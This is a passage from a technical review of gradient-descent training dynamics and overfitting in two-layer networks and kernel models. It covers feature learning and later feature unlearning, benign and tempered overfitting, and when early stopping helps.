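Between times of order one and order $m$, both errors stay close to 0.045. Montanari and Urbani calculate the leading correction for finite width and find that $a$ drifts upwards by an amount proportional to $t/m$. In the cubic example, the projection falls by 0.76 for each unit increase in $a$. The drift is negligible until $t$ becomes comparable to $m$, so training can stop at any time on the plateau with nearly the same error.

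In the numerical solutions, the plateau ends at a time of order $m$. The second-layer weights then grow to order $\sqrt m$ and the training error falls to zero. The projection shrinks to order $1/\sqrt m$, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The product $av$ stays close to one throughout this period.

A first-layer weight vector has a fixed length, so as it turns towards directions that help to fit the noise, less of it remains along $u$. A larger $a$ can compensate for this in the linear component, whose share of the prediction stays at $av\approx1$. The network still loses the cubic component, which it learned later, as its share of the prediction falls to $av^3\approx 1/a^2$. That share is 25% at $a=2$ and 4% at $a=5$, and it vanishes when $a$ is of order $\sqrt m$.

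Write $\gamma = a/\sqrt m$ for the rescaled second-layer weight. In a wide network that has lost the feature, the test error is about

$$0.128 + 0.083\,\gamma^2 .$$

The constant is the sum of the unavoidable 0.045 and 0.083 (half of 1/6) from the lost cubic component. The $\gamma^2$ term comes from the nonlinear outputs of neurons that point in directions unrelated to the target. If $\gamma$ ends at 0.5, the test error is 0.149, more than three times its value on the plateau.

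Most of this increase is bias. The cubic component is missing from the prediction for every draw of the label noise, so it is missing from the average over draws. The squared bias falls almost to zero while the network learns the direction, then later rises to at least 0.083. This cannot happen with fixed features, where the bias can only fall during training. Variance over the label noise can account for at most the $\gamma^2$ term.

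$\gamma$ stops growing close to the smallest value at which gradient flow can interpolate. A network with a small initialisation therefore ends with nearly the least complex second layer that fits the labels, but this low complexity does not preserve the feature.

### Starting with large second-layer weights

If the second-layer weights instead start at $a=\gamma_0\sqrt m$, the network learns only the linear component within a time of order $1/m$, as the neural tangent kernel predicts. Each first-layer weight vector changes by only order $1/\sqrt m$ in that time. The test error reaches a plateau at $0.128+0.083\,\gamma_0^2$, which is 0.212 for $\gamma_0=1$. No choice of $\gamma_0$ on this scale brings the plateau below 0.128, although the best possible error is 0.045.

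At times of order one, the first-layer weights turn through large angles, but perpendicular to the hidden direction. The training error falls while the test error does not change. Large first-layer movement is therefore not evidence of feature learning, because here it only fits the noise.

The part of the target that the network has not learned also acts as extra noise. In the example, this raises the variance the network has to fit from 0.09 to $0.09 + 0.167 = 0.257$. The value of $\gamma$ needed for interpolation is proportional to the square root of this variance, so it is 1.7 times what the label noise alone would require.

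If $\gamma_0$ is above that threshold, the training error goes to zero at times of order one. If $\gamma_0$ is below it, the training error stays at a positive value until the second layer grows. Over times of order $m$, $\gamma$ rises towards the threshold, the training error falls to zero and the test error rises with $\gamma$.

During this slow growth, the training error is close to the value it would settle at if the second layer were frozen at its current size. Everything else adjusts quickly, so $\gamma$ alone determines how far overfitting has gone. A network with a small initialisation follows almost the same curve once its weights reach order $\sqrt m$. Montanari and Urbani find close agreement in their numerical solutions but leave open whether it is exact.

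With a large initialisation, a finite-width network can have a lower final test error than an infinitely wide one. This happens when the activation and target also have a quadratic component. The error then approaches its infinite-width value from below, with a difference of roughly $1/\sqrt m$ in the numerical solutions. Montanari and Urbani suggest that at finite width the small projection on $u$ is still enough to learn some of the quadratic component. Without a quadratic component, the error approached its limit from above, and faster.

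### What the theorems establish

Two results in the paper are rigorous. For a small start and a bounded activation, Montanari and Urbani prove that with high probability every second-layer weight satisfies $|a_i(t)| \le a_0 + a_1 t$ for a constant $a_1$, and that

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \frac{C\,(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

The right side is small while $t$ is much less than $m^{1/4}$, so overfitting cannot start before then. For a million neurons, ignoring constants, this rules out overfitting until a time of about 32, whereas in the mean-field analysis overfitting starts at a time of about a million.

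Much of the gap comes from the bound on the weights. Its proof uses only the fact that the training error never rises, which shows that the weights grow at most at a constant rate. It does not use the fact that the noise correlates only weakly with any neuron. If one could prove that the weights grow only as $t/\sqrt m$, the same inequality would rule out overfitting up to times of order $m^{3/4}$. That is still short of $m$, because the inequality contains the square of the weights.

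The other theorem shows that the equations for $v$ and $a$ describe a wide network accurately up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. For a million neurons this is about 2.4, again ignoring constants. In the example with $\alpha=0.3$, the network has learned about half of the linear component by then. The plateau and the loss of the feature come later, so the support for them is the heuristic analysis and numerical evidence.

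The estimate of order $m$ also runs into a difficulty in extremely wide networks. Suppose all neurons share the same $a$ and $v$, as they do in the mean-field solution, and suppose $a$ has grown to 2. The test error in the cubic example is then at least 0.086, because no $v$ brings both $2v$ and $2v^3$ close to one. The training error never rises, so it is still at most about 0.045. The gap between the two must therefore exceed 0.04. But at a fixed $a$ the gap can be at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, which is smaller than 0.04 once the network is wide enough. In that case $a$ could never reach 2, and the network would stay near the plateau forever. (Montanari and Urbani prove the limit on the gap for bounded activations, and the argument also works for those if they have both a linear and a nonlinear component.)

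The numerical solutions do overfit, so they must belong to networks below that width. Montanari and Urbani acknowledge that their range of widths is too narrow to determine how the duration of the final period scales with $m$. In a real network, the neurons can become different, so some could keep the hidden direction while others fit the noise. This would remove the obstacle, but the equations for identical neurons don't determine how long it would take. The estimate of order $m$ is therefore better supported for moderately wide networks than for infinitely wide ones.

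### The simulations

Montanari and Urbani also trained two-layer networks by stochastic gradient descent, without the Gaussian approximation. For the cubic example with noise standard deviation 0.3, they used 200 input dimensions and 60 training examples per neuron. They compared the second-layer weights, training error and test error with the mean-field predictions throughout training, including the late stage, when the two errors diverge.

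In runs on pure noise with standard deviation 0.6, the second-layer weights stayed roughly constant until a time that increased with the width $m$. The training error then dropped rapidly to zero. The curves of $a/\sqrt m$ against $t/m$ nearly coincided for different widths. This is direct evidence that fitting noise takes time of order $m$ at these sizes. The theory matched these runs closely despite its Gaussian approximation.

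The simulations share the theory's main restrictions, which are unstructured inputs, a target that depends on one direction, and first-layer weights of fixed length. The method extends to unconstrained weights and to a penalty on their size, but the paper does not work out either case, so it does not show how much the loss of the learned feature depends on the fixed length.

### More width without more data

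*A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025), a summary from Urbani's institute, IPhT, describes a larger separation between feature learning and overfitting in bigger models, and suggests that this explains why huge overparameterised networks work. However, the analysis keeps $n/(md)$ fixed as the networks grow, so a network with ten times as many neurons also gets ten times as many examples.

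The result differs if the width grows but the dataset does not. Montanari and Urbani study this case with labels that are pure noise of variance one, all second-layer weights frozen at one, and a different activation. A very wide network can interpolate these labels if there are fewer than about 1.18 examples per input dimension. Its second-layer weights do not need to grow, because Bartlett's bound depends on $n/d$ and not on the width itself.

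Overfitting still takes a time proportional to $m$. But a network learns the hidden direction at a speed proportional to $\alpha = n/(md)$, which now falls as $1/m$, so learning the feature also takes a time proportional to $m$. Extra width alone therefore does not separate the two processes. Accordingly, in the abstract of the conference version, Montanari and Urbani state the separation for a large number of examples per input dimension as well as a large width.

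### Which parts of the target come first

The cubic example is unusually favourable because the target has the same shape as a neuron's activation. In general the shape $\varphi$ is unknown, and neurons with different weights must combine to reproduce it. Raphaël Berthier, Montanari and Kangjie Zhou conjectured that if the second layer trains much faster than the first, such a network learns the constant, linear, quadratic and higher components of $\varphi$ one after another, on separate time scales.

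Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove the first steps of this conjecture. They consider an infinitely wide network that follows gradient flow on the full data distribution, with no label noise and a second layer that trains $1/\varepsilon$ times faster than the first. Let $\varphi_k$ and $c_k$ be the coefficients of the degree-$k$ component in the target and the activation, all of which they assume to be positive. Training then lowers

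$$\frac12\sum_{k\ge0}\Bigl(\varphi_k - c_k\,\langle a\,v^k\rangle\Bigr)^2,$$

where the brackets denote an average over neurons, which can now have different values of $a$ and $v$. All projections start at zero.

The constant component ($k=0$) does not involve $v$, so the fast second layer can learn it immediately, within a time of about $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)/c_0^2$. The linear component needs both layers. While it is small, $a$ grows at a rate proportional to $v/\varepsilon$ and $v$ at a rate proportional to $a$, so both grow exponentially at the rate $c_1\varphi_1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The network has learned the component once the differences between second-layer weights have grown by a factor of order $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$, which takes a time of about

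$$\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{4\,c_1\varphi_1}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and all coefficients equal to one, the times are 0.0009 for the constant component and 0.023 for the linear one. The quadratic component takes at least order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is 0.1 here, ignoring constants.

For the quadratic component, Gerbelot and Mourrat analyse only how learning begins, in a simplified version of the equations. They show that the terms for components the network has already learned, which the earlier calculation dropped, are needed because the network must keep the constant and linear parts correct while it learns the quadratic part. A small fraction of the neurons grows strongly, and the others adjust to preserve what the network has learned.

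These results strengthen the case for the order of learning, but they concern a network that cannot overfit because it has unlimited clean data. They also depend on the two layers learning at very different speeds, whereas Montanari and Urbani train both at the same rate.

### Many hidden directions

The long plateau arises when the target is simple compared with the amount of data. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) studies a target that becomes more complex as the problem grows. The target is a two-layer network with a quadratic activation and a width proportional to the input dimension $d$. The trained network's width is also proportional to $d$, and the number of examples is $n=\rho\,d^2$ for a fixed $\rho$. The ratio $n/(md)$ therefore stays fixed, as in the setting with one hidden direction.

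A quadratic neuron depends on its weight vector only through the products of pairs of weights. All that matters about the trained network is therefore the $d\times d$ matrix $Z=WW^\top$, where the columns of $W$ are the suitably scaled weight vectors, and the target has a matrix $Z_*$ of the same kind. The output is linear in $Z$, but gradient flow acts on $W$, which makes training nonlinear. With unlimited data, and no penalty on the weights, it follows

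$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 2\,(Z_* - WW^\top)\,W .$$

With a finite dataset, Martin and colleagues find that training behaves as if a random symmetric matrix were added to $Z_*$. They use a form of dynamical mean-field theory with its own Gaussian approximation, and their equations also contain a memory of earlier errors. At any moment, the variance of the random matrix's entries is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\Bigl(\text{current squared error in } Z + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Bigr).$$

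Label noise and the limited number of examples both disturb training, the latter even when every label is exact. Doubling the dataset halves the variance for a given error.

For a fixed $\rho$, this disturbance does not weaken relative to the signal as the network, the dimension and the dataset grow together. It acts at times of order one, while the network is still learning the target. With one hidden direction, the number of samples grew faster than the $d$ numbers needed to specify the target, and larger networks could train for longer before overfitting. Here the target has of order $d^2$ unknown numbers and the number of samples grows only at the same rate, so the equations give no reason for overfitting to start later in larger networks.

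Numerical experiments confirm that overfitting can occur during training in this model. The theory also predicts that when networks are trained to the end on noisy labels with a penalty on the weights, the test error can rise and then fall again as the number of examples increases. If the number of neurons is above a threshold smaller than $d$, gradient flow reaches the lowest penalised training loss that any network of this kind can attain. Narrower networks can get stuck at a higher loss.

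Parts of this analysis are also heuristic, and its predictions are supported by simulations, mostly with 100 input dimensions. Its main results are for fixed second-layer weights, so they do not test whether slow growth of those weights would delay overfitting when there are many hidden directions. Martin and colleagues derive the equations for a trainable second layer but leave analysing them to later work.

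## Fitting the noise without losing accuracy

In the previous section's regression example, a wide two-layer network lost part of what it had learned when it began to fit the noise, and its test error more than tripled. Other models fit every noisy label and still reach nearly the lowest possible test error, though stopping them earlier might have lowered it further. A model can also finish training with a test error well above the lowest possible, even if its error was never lower earlier in training.

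### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies methods that fit noisy labels by how their test error changes as the number of examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the best possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. In classification, catastrophic overfitting means ending up no better than random guessing.

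A simple tempered method predicts the label of the nearest training example. It fits every training label, so the noise in each label also affects predictions for nearby inputs. In regression, its excess error converges to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped, it misclassifies about 10% of new inputs, however much training data there is. With one-dimensional inputs, joining neighbouring training points with straight segments is also tempered, but passing a single high-degree polynomial through all of them is catastrophic.

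### Hiding noise in weak directions

Linear regression is the clearest example of benign overfitting. With more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the shortest of them, a well-known fact that *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) takes as its starting point. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this solution predicts well.

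Suppose a model is trained on $n=1{,}000$ examples whose inputs vary strongly in 10 directions, with eigenvalue 1, and weakly in $p=100{,}000$ others, with eigenvalue $\delta=0.0001$. In the weak directions, each input has squared length of about $p\delta=10$, but any two inputs are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore use these directions to correct its prediction at one training input with little effect on the others. A new input is also almost perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the corrections barely change the prediction there. Fitting the noise in one label adds about $\sigma^2/p$ to the variance of a new prediction, so fitting it in all $n$ labels adds about $\sigma^2 n/p$, or 1% of the noise variance.

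The 10 strong directions add the usual $\sigma^2/n$ each, another 1% in total. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this sum. Up to constant factors, the error due to label noise is

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\Bigr), \qquad R=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{j>k}\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_{j>k}\lambda_j^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of strong directions, and $R$ is the effective number of weak ones, which equals $p$ when the weak directions all have the same eigenvalue. Formally, $k$ is the smallest number for which the remaining eigenvalues add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. Overfitting is benign only if $k$ is much smaller than $n$ and $R$ is much larger than $n$.

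The weak directions also take up some of the signal. They act on the strong directions like a ridge penalty, so the model fits $1{,}000/(1{,}000+10)$, or 99%, of each strong coefficient. If the weak eigenvalues were 0.01, it would fit only half of each. There must therefore be many weak directions, but the sum of their eigenvalues must be small compared with $n$.

The sequence model gives a very different answer here because it treats all 100,000 weak coefficients as independent. At convergence, it predicts a noise error of $p\sigma^2/n=100\sigma^2$. In fact, the weights stop changing once training has fitted the 1,000 labels, and by then it has fitted only about 1% of each noisy weak coefficient. The sequence model is accurate only while training has fitted far fewer than $n$ modes.

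If the eigenvalues stay fixed as $n$ grows, they must decay very slowly for overfitting to be benign. Bartlett and colleagues show that eigenvalues proportional to $1/(j\ln^{\beta}(j+1))$ with $\beta>1$ decay slowly enough, but that a power law $j^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>1$ does not. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the input dimension is finite but grows faster than $n$, because the weak eigenvalues can then all be equal. These theorems do not directly apply to wide networks in fixed-feature training, because they assume that an input's components are independent after rescaling.

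Mallinar and colleagues used an approximation from statistical physics to calculate the test error at the end of training for kernels with power-law eigenvalues. The error tends to $\gamma\sigma^2$, an excess of $(\gamma-1)\sigma^2$ over the noise variance, so overfitting is tempered. With $\gamma=2$ the excess equals the noise variance, whereas stopping at the right time gave an excess of about 0.002 in the earlier example with the same $\gamma$, $s=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and 10,000 examples. For the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network on $d$-dimensional data, $\gamma=1+1/d$, so the excess is $\sigma^2/d$. A Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power, overfits catastrophically.

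### Two-layer ReLU networks in low and high dimension

Dimension has a similar effect on networks that learn their features. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) studied a simple classification problem in which every input belongs to the positive class and a fraction $r$ of the training labels are flipped. Once gradient flow on the logistic loss classifies every training example as labelled, the weights keep growing, but their relative sizes approach those of a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training output the labelled sign and a size of at least one.

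In one dimension, overfitting is tempered. Kornowski and colleagues prove that if training reaches a local minimum of this problem, the network misclassifies a fraction of new inputs proportional to $r$ for large $n$. When a mislabelled input lies between two correctly labelled ones, the output rises in a straight line from $-1$ at the mislabelled input to $+1$ at the next, so the network misclassifies half of that gap. There are about $rn$ mislabelled inputs and the average gap is about $1/n$ long, so the misclassified share stays roughly proportional to $r$ as $n$ grows. For stationary points that are not local minima, they prove only that the error is between order $r^5$ and order $\sqrt r$.

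In high dimension, overfitting can be benign. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere and $d$ exceeds $n^2$ by constant and logarithmic factors, the test error falls exponentially with $d$. In this case, the network can fit the labels with the smallest weights by using the neurons' bias terms to make the output positive everywhere and adding a separate correction for each flipped label. The squared size of the weights then grows with the number of flipped labels. If the network instead fitted each correctly labelled input separately, it would grow with the number of correct labels, which is much larger. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, a correction for one has little effect elsewhere. The theorem assumes that $r$ is small and that training ends with weights close to the smallest possible. It holds at any width that can fit the data.

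Without bias terms, a network with two neurons that fits even one flipped label misclassifies at least half of all new inputs. With $m$ neurons, the error of a network that fits a flipped label is at least $2^{-m}$. Both bounds hold for any dimension and any number of examples.

In experiments with 1,000 neurons and 500 or 2,000 examples, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension $d$ grew relative to the number of examples $n$, well before $d$ reached $n^2$. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 neurons made little difference. The patch model of Kou and colleagues also showed benign overfitting in high dimension, similarly because random noise patches hardly overlap.

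Fitting the noise harms accuracy more in low-dimensional regression. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) studies two-layer networks with one input that fit noisy data exactly using the smallest possible weights. Their overfitting is tempered when measured by average absolute error but catastrophic when measured by average squared error, which gives more weight to rare, very large errors.

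*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit for any fixed dimension and a range of smoothness conditions. Roughness here means the size of a function and its derivatives. If a function fits noisy labels and is at most a constant factor rougher than necessary, its excess error does not shrink to zero as $n\to\infty$. Such a function cannot return quickly from a noisy label to the target, so each noisy label causes error across a region comparable in width to the distance to the next example, and together these regions fill a constant share of the space. A benign interpolator in low dimension must therefore have a very narrow spike at each noisy label.

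Networks need not be this smooth, and Park and colleagues (2025) obtain benign overfitting in fixed dimension by choosing the initial weights in a special way. Tempered overfitting also has causes other than smoothness. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that it occurs in the smallest network that fits the data and in a network chosen at random from those that fit, provided the input dimension is not too large.

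### Comparing the end of training with earlier times

None of these results shows whether stopping earlier would have been better. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network on five-dimensional inputs whose labels were the constant 1 plus noise of variance 1. The test error came close to its best possible value early in training, then rose once the training error fell below the noise variance. It ended at a level that did not improve with more data. Overfitting was tempered, and stopping early would have lowered the test error considerably.

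Other models behave differently. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) describes a stage in which the training error falls to zero while the test error stays roughly constant, so the exact stopping time matters little. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) identifies kernel regression tasks for which any substantial ridge penalty reduces accuracy, and calls overfitting in these cases "obligatory". However, this result compares different penalties, not different times in one training run.

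Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study a solvable kernel model with many random labels. They calculate whether test error is lowest at a finite time or only when training has fitted every label.

### A linear rule and a kernel with two strengths

The data come from a model the two researchers had introduced with Gabriele Farné in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026). Inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. A hidden vector $w_*$ gives each input a score $w_*\cdot x/\sqrt d$, and the true class is the sign of that score. A fraction $1-r$ of the training labels follow this rule. The rest are random, with both classes equally likely, and stay fixed throughout training. The test error is the fraction of new inputs whose predicted class differs from the true class. Both $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $n/d$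 fixed.

The kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, $k(x,x')=h(x\cdot x'/d)$ for a smooth nonlinear function $h$. Two numbers describe it:

$$\mu_1^2=h'(0), \qquad \mu_*^2=h(1)-h(0)-h'(0).$$

The first is the strength of its linear part, and the second is the combined strength of all higher-order parts. For two different inputs, $x\cdot x'/d$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the higher-order terms are negligible. For an input compared with itself it equals one, and they contribute fully. The matrix of kernel values on the training set is therefore close to

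$$\mu_1^2\,C+\mu_*^2\,I, \qquad C=\frac{XX^\top}{d},$$

apart from a constant part that does not affect the limiting errors. The higher-order part lets the model adjust its output at one training input at a time. A new input differs from all the training inputs, so only the linear part contributes to its prediction.

Take a direction in which $C$ has eigenvalue $s$, and write $b=(\mu_*/\mu_1)^2$. When training starts from zero, the fractions of the labels that the model has fitted in this direction are

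$$\underbrace{1-e^{-\tau(s+b)}}_{\text{at the training inputs}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{s}{s+b}\bigl(1-e^{-\tau(s+b)}\bigr)}_{\text{in predictions on new inputs}},$$

where $\tau$ is training time in suitable units. At the end of training the first fraction is one, because the model fits every label. The second is only $s/(s+b)$, which is the ridge filter with penalty $b$. The remaining $b/(s+b)$ of the label is in the higher-order part and does not reach new inputs. The weak directions in linear regression had the same effect on the strong ones.

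### When stopping early helps

Whether training should run to the end depends on whether this built-in penalty is large enough. The labels contain the rule's score with coefficient $\rho=(1-r)\sqrt{2/\pi}$, because a standard Gaussian number and its own sign have a correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The rest of the label has variance $1-\rho^2$ and acts as noise. If the model passes a fraction $F$ of the label in a direction on to new predictions, the expected squared error for the score component $\rho\,w_*\cdot x/\sqrt d$ is proportional to

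$$\rho^2(1-F)^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{F^2}{s}.$$

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Their sum is smallest at

$$F=\frac{s}{s+b_c}, \qquad b_c=\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-r)^2}-1 .$$

If $b\ge b_c$, the final filter $s/(s+b)$ is no larger than this ideal one in any direction. The filter therefore approaches the ideal in every direction throughout training, and the error keeps falling. If $b<b_c$, the filter eventually exceeds the ideal in every direction and the error rises again.

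Classification error needs a separate argument, since it depends only on the relative weight of the directions. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that the boundary is the same. Late in training, the variance a direction adds per unit of signal is proportional to $(s+b_c)/(s+b)$, and the directions with the smallest $s$ are the last to finish. When $b<b_c$ this ratio is highest for exactly those directions, so the last stage of training adds more noise than it is worth. When $b>b_c$ the ratio is lowest there, and the last stage helps. At the boundary itself, the error also falls until the end. Stopping early therefore gives a lower test error exactly when

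$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_*}>c(r)=\Bigl[\frac{\pi}{2(1-r)^2}-1\Bigr]^{-1/2}.$$

With 10% random labels, $c(0.1)\approx1.03$, so early stopping helps if the linear part is at least slightly stronger than the higher-order part. The threshold falls to 0.83 at $r=0.2$ and 0.44 at $r=0.5$, so more label noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. As $r$ approaches zero, the threshold rises only to 1.32, because a linear score cannot reproduce labels of exactly $\pm1$ and the misfit acts as noise even when every label is correct. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\eta(1-x\cdot x'/d)}$ and $r=0.1$, early stopping helps when $\eta$ is below about 1.2, because smaller values make the kernel more nearly linear.

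In the sequence model, late training always adds error if there is any noise, because the filter tends to one in every mode and each mode eventually passes the time at which its error is lowest. This result differs because the filter for new predictions never exceeds $s/(s+b)$, even at interpolation. Variance still rises and bias still falls throughout training, but the model can fit all the labels before the rise in variance outweighs the fall in bias.

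Adding data does not move the boundary. In the units used earlier for ridge regression, the built-in penalty is $b\,d/n$ and the ideal one is $b_c\,d/n$. Both shrink in the same proportion as $n$ grows, so whichever is larger stays larger. In the proof, $n/d$ affects only which values of $s$ occur and how often, and the comparison of $b$ with $b_c$ holds for any spread of values. Changing the size of the initial weights does not move the boundary either. Nor do unequal input variances, provided that they are bounded and the rule's direction is unrelated to them. A rule that lies along the input directions with the most variance could shift the boundary.

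### How much stopping gains, and the best kernel

The test errors below follow from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's formulas for $n=d$, 10% random labels and a start from zero.

| $\mu_1/\mu_*$ | Built-in penalty $b$ | Error after fitting every label | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 36.9% | 28.5% |
| 1.03 | 0.94 | 28.4% | 28.4%, at the end |
| 0.32 | 10 | 29.6% | 29.6%, at the end |

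The nearly linear kernel has almost no built-in penalty, and stopping at the right time lowers its error by more than eight percentage points. The last kernel never benefits from stopping early, but it leaves too much of the signal in the higher-order part and ends with a higher error than the boundary kernel. A model can therefore perform poorly even if its error doesn't rise late in training.

In the case Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot, early stopping improves accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The kernel has $\mu_1/\mu_*=0.73$, so stopping early helps only when more than 26% of the labels are random. At that noise level, the kernel's built-in penalty of 1.89 already provides much of the shrinkage needed, and the rest matters little because the predicted class doesn't depend on the overall size of the output. With $n=d$ and half the labels random, the fully trained model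 has an error of 37.9%, and no filter can bring it below 37.8%. The number of examples affects how much early stopping helps, but not whether it helps.

The boundary kernel beats all the others at every training time because only its final filter has the ideal shape. Classification error is lowest only when the relative weights of the directions match $s/(s+b_c)$. A kernel with a different $b$ ends with the wrong weights, and at any finite time the factor $1-e^{-\tau(s+b)}$ distorts them. For a kernel with $b<b_c$, an explicit ridge penalty can make up the difference exactly, so tuned ridge beats every stopping time. The boundary kernel reaches the same error as tuned ridge and also fits all the training labels, which tuned ridge does not. In the table, early stopping comes within a tenth of a point of that error, so its disadvantage can be very small.

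Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked the formulas against simulations with full Gaussian kernels in up to 4,000 dimensions, and the predicted curves matched the simulated ones. In some runs the model fitted the random labels well before its test error stopped improving, although its features never changed.

### Experiments on images

The theory followed the image experiments from the opening section. In those experiments, fixed-feature and shallow models got worse late in training, whereas large, deep networks did best after fitting every random label. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová built a training set of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, made up of 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars, each labelled cat or dog at random. They measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs. They trained the networks with trainable features for 1,500 epochs on the square loss, without data augmentation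 or a weight penalty, and each curve is an average of about 30 runs. The pattern also held with cross-entropy loss and augmented images, and for one residual network tested with up to 80% random labels.

Two features of the main experiment could make overfitting look less harmful than it is. First, only the car images have random labels, so a network might memorise them without affecting how it classifies cats and dogs. In a further test, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gave random labels to some of the cats and dogs instead. The larger, deeper networks again did best after fitting them all, although with the square loss some then showed a visible rise in test error. Second, the networks had not strictly interpolated the training data. They classified every training image as labelled, but their square loss was still positive and falling after 1,500 epochs, so the experiment does not reach the endpoint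 the theory describes.

Deep networks sometimes lose accuracy late in training. Mallinar and colleagues trained wide residual networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs, with some labels flipped. With early stopping, the test error approached zero as the dataset grew, but networks trained to fit every label ended with an error roughly proportional to the flip rate. The two studies differ in the difficulty of the task, the kind of label noise and the training method, and no experiment has isolated which of these differences matters.

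The kernel theory shows that a model can fit many random labels without any late loss of accuracy, but it does not explain why large, deep networks do so, because its features are fixed and its rule is linear. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how training builds a representation with a similar balance between shared structure and room for individual labels. Learning features does not by itself prevent the late loss, since their two-layer convolutional network still got worse late in training even though both layers were trained.

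## Networks that converge without fitting the noise

The models in the previous section fitted every noisy label by the end of training. A network can also finish training without fitting most of the noise, even when it has many more weights than examples. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves this for networks that start with small weights and learn a linear target from many examples. Stopping early does little to reduce overfitting in that case, because these networks fit little of the noise even when fully trained.

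### Small neurons turn before they grow

Take a ReLU network with no bias terms and no factor in front of the sum, and start its $m$ neurons with weights of order $s/\sqrt m$, where the scale $s$ is small. The output is close to zero at first, so the error on each example is close to the label itself. A neuron with output weight $a$ and first-layer weights $w$ then follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,g(w), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = w\cdot g(w), \qquad g(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0} y_i\,x_i .$$

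The vector $g(w)$ is the sum of the inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by its label. The neuron turns towards $g(w)$ if $a$ is positive and towards $-g(w)$ if $a$ is negative. When $g(w)$ has length of order one, the neuron's direction can change completely in one unit of time, while the size of its weights changes only by a constant factor. The weights take a time of order $\ln(1/s)$ to grow large enough to affect the output, and by then almost all the neurons have turned.

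Hartmut Maennel, Olivier Bousquet and Sylvain Gelly described this early alignment phase in 2018. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for general datasets in which the required scale $s$ does not depend on the width. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports the same order in simulations with stochastic gradient descent on 2,000 examples. The neurons first aligned, while the loss barely changed, and the neurons then grew.

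### Why many examples leave only two directions

A neuron stops turning when $w$ is parallel to $g(w)$. The number of such directions depends on the data. With $n$ orthogonal inputs, there are on the order of $2^n$ directions, because each set of active inputs gives a different $g(w)$. With many examples in a fixed dimension, $g(w)$ approaches its average over the data distribution.

Suppose the labels are $y=\theta\cdot x+\xi$, and the inputs $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. The label noise $\xi$ averages to zero. The product $xx^\top$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so any half of the input space contributes half of the total:

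$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf 1_{w\cdot x>0}\;y\,x\bigr] = \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta, \qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

The right side does not depend on $w$, so all neurons with positive output weights turn towards $\Sigma\theta$ and all neurons with negative output weights turn towards $-\Sigma\theta$, wherever they started.

On a finite dataset, $g(w)$ differs from this average by at most order $\sqrt{d^2\ln n/n}$, for all directions $w$ at once. In the proof, this difference must be smaller than order $1/\sqrt d$ so that the positive neurons end up active on exactly the training inputs with $\theta\cdot x>0$ and the negative neurons on the others. This requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^3\ln d$.

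### Two least-squares fits

Let $u_+$ be the sum of $a_iw_i$ over the positive neurons and $u_-$ the sum over the negative ones. After alignment, the network's output is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}u_+\cdot x & \text{if } \theta\cdot x>0,\\ u_-\cdot x & \text{if } \theta\cdot x<0.\end{cases}$$

It now depends on only $2d$ numbers, however many neurons there are. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the neurons stay active on the same training inputs for the rest of training, and that $u_+$ and $u_-$ converge to the ordinary least-squares solutions on the two halves of the data. The theorem holds at any width if $s$ is at most of order $1/d$ and $n$ is at least of order $d^3\ln d$. The probability of failure is of order $d^2/n+2^{-m}$.

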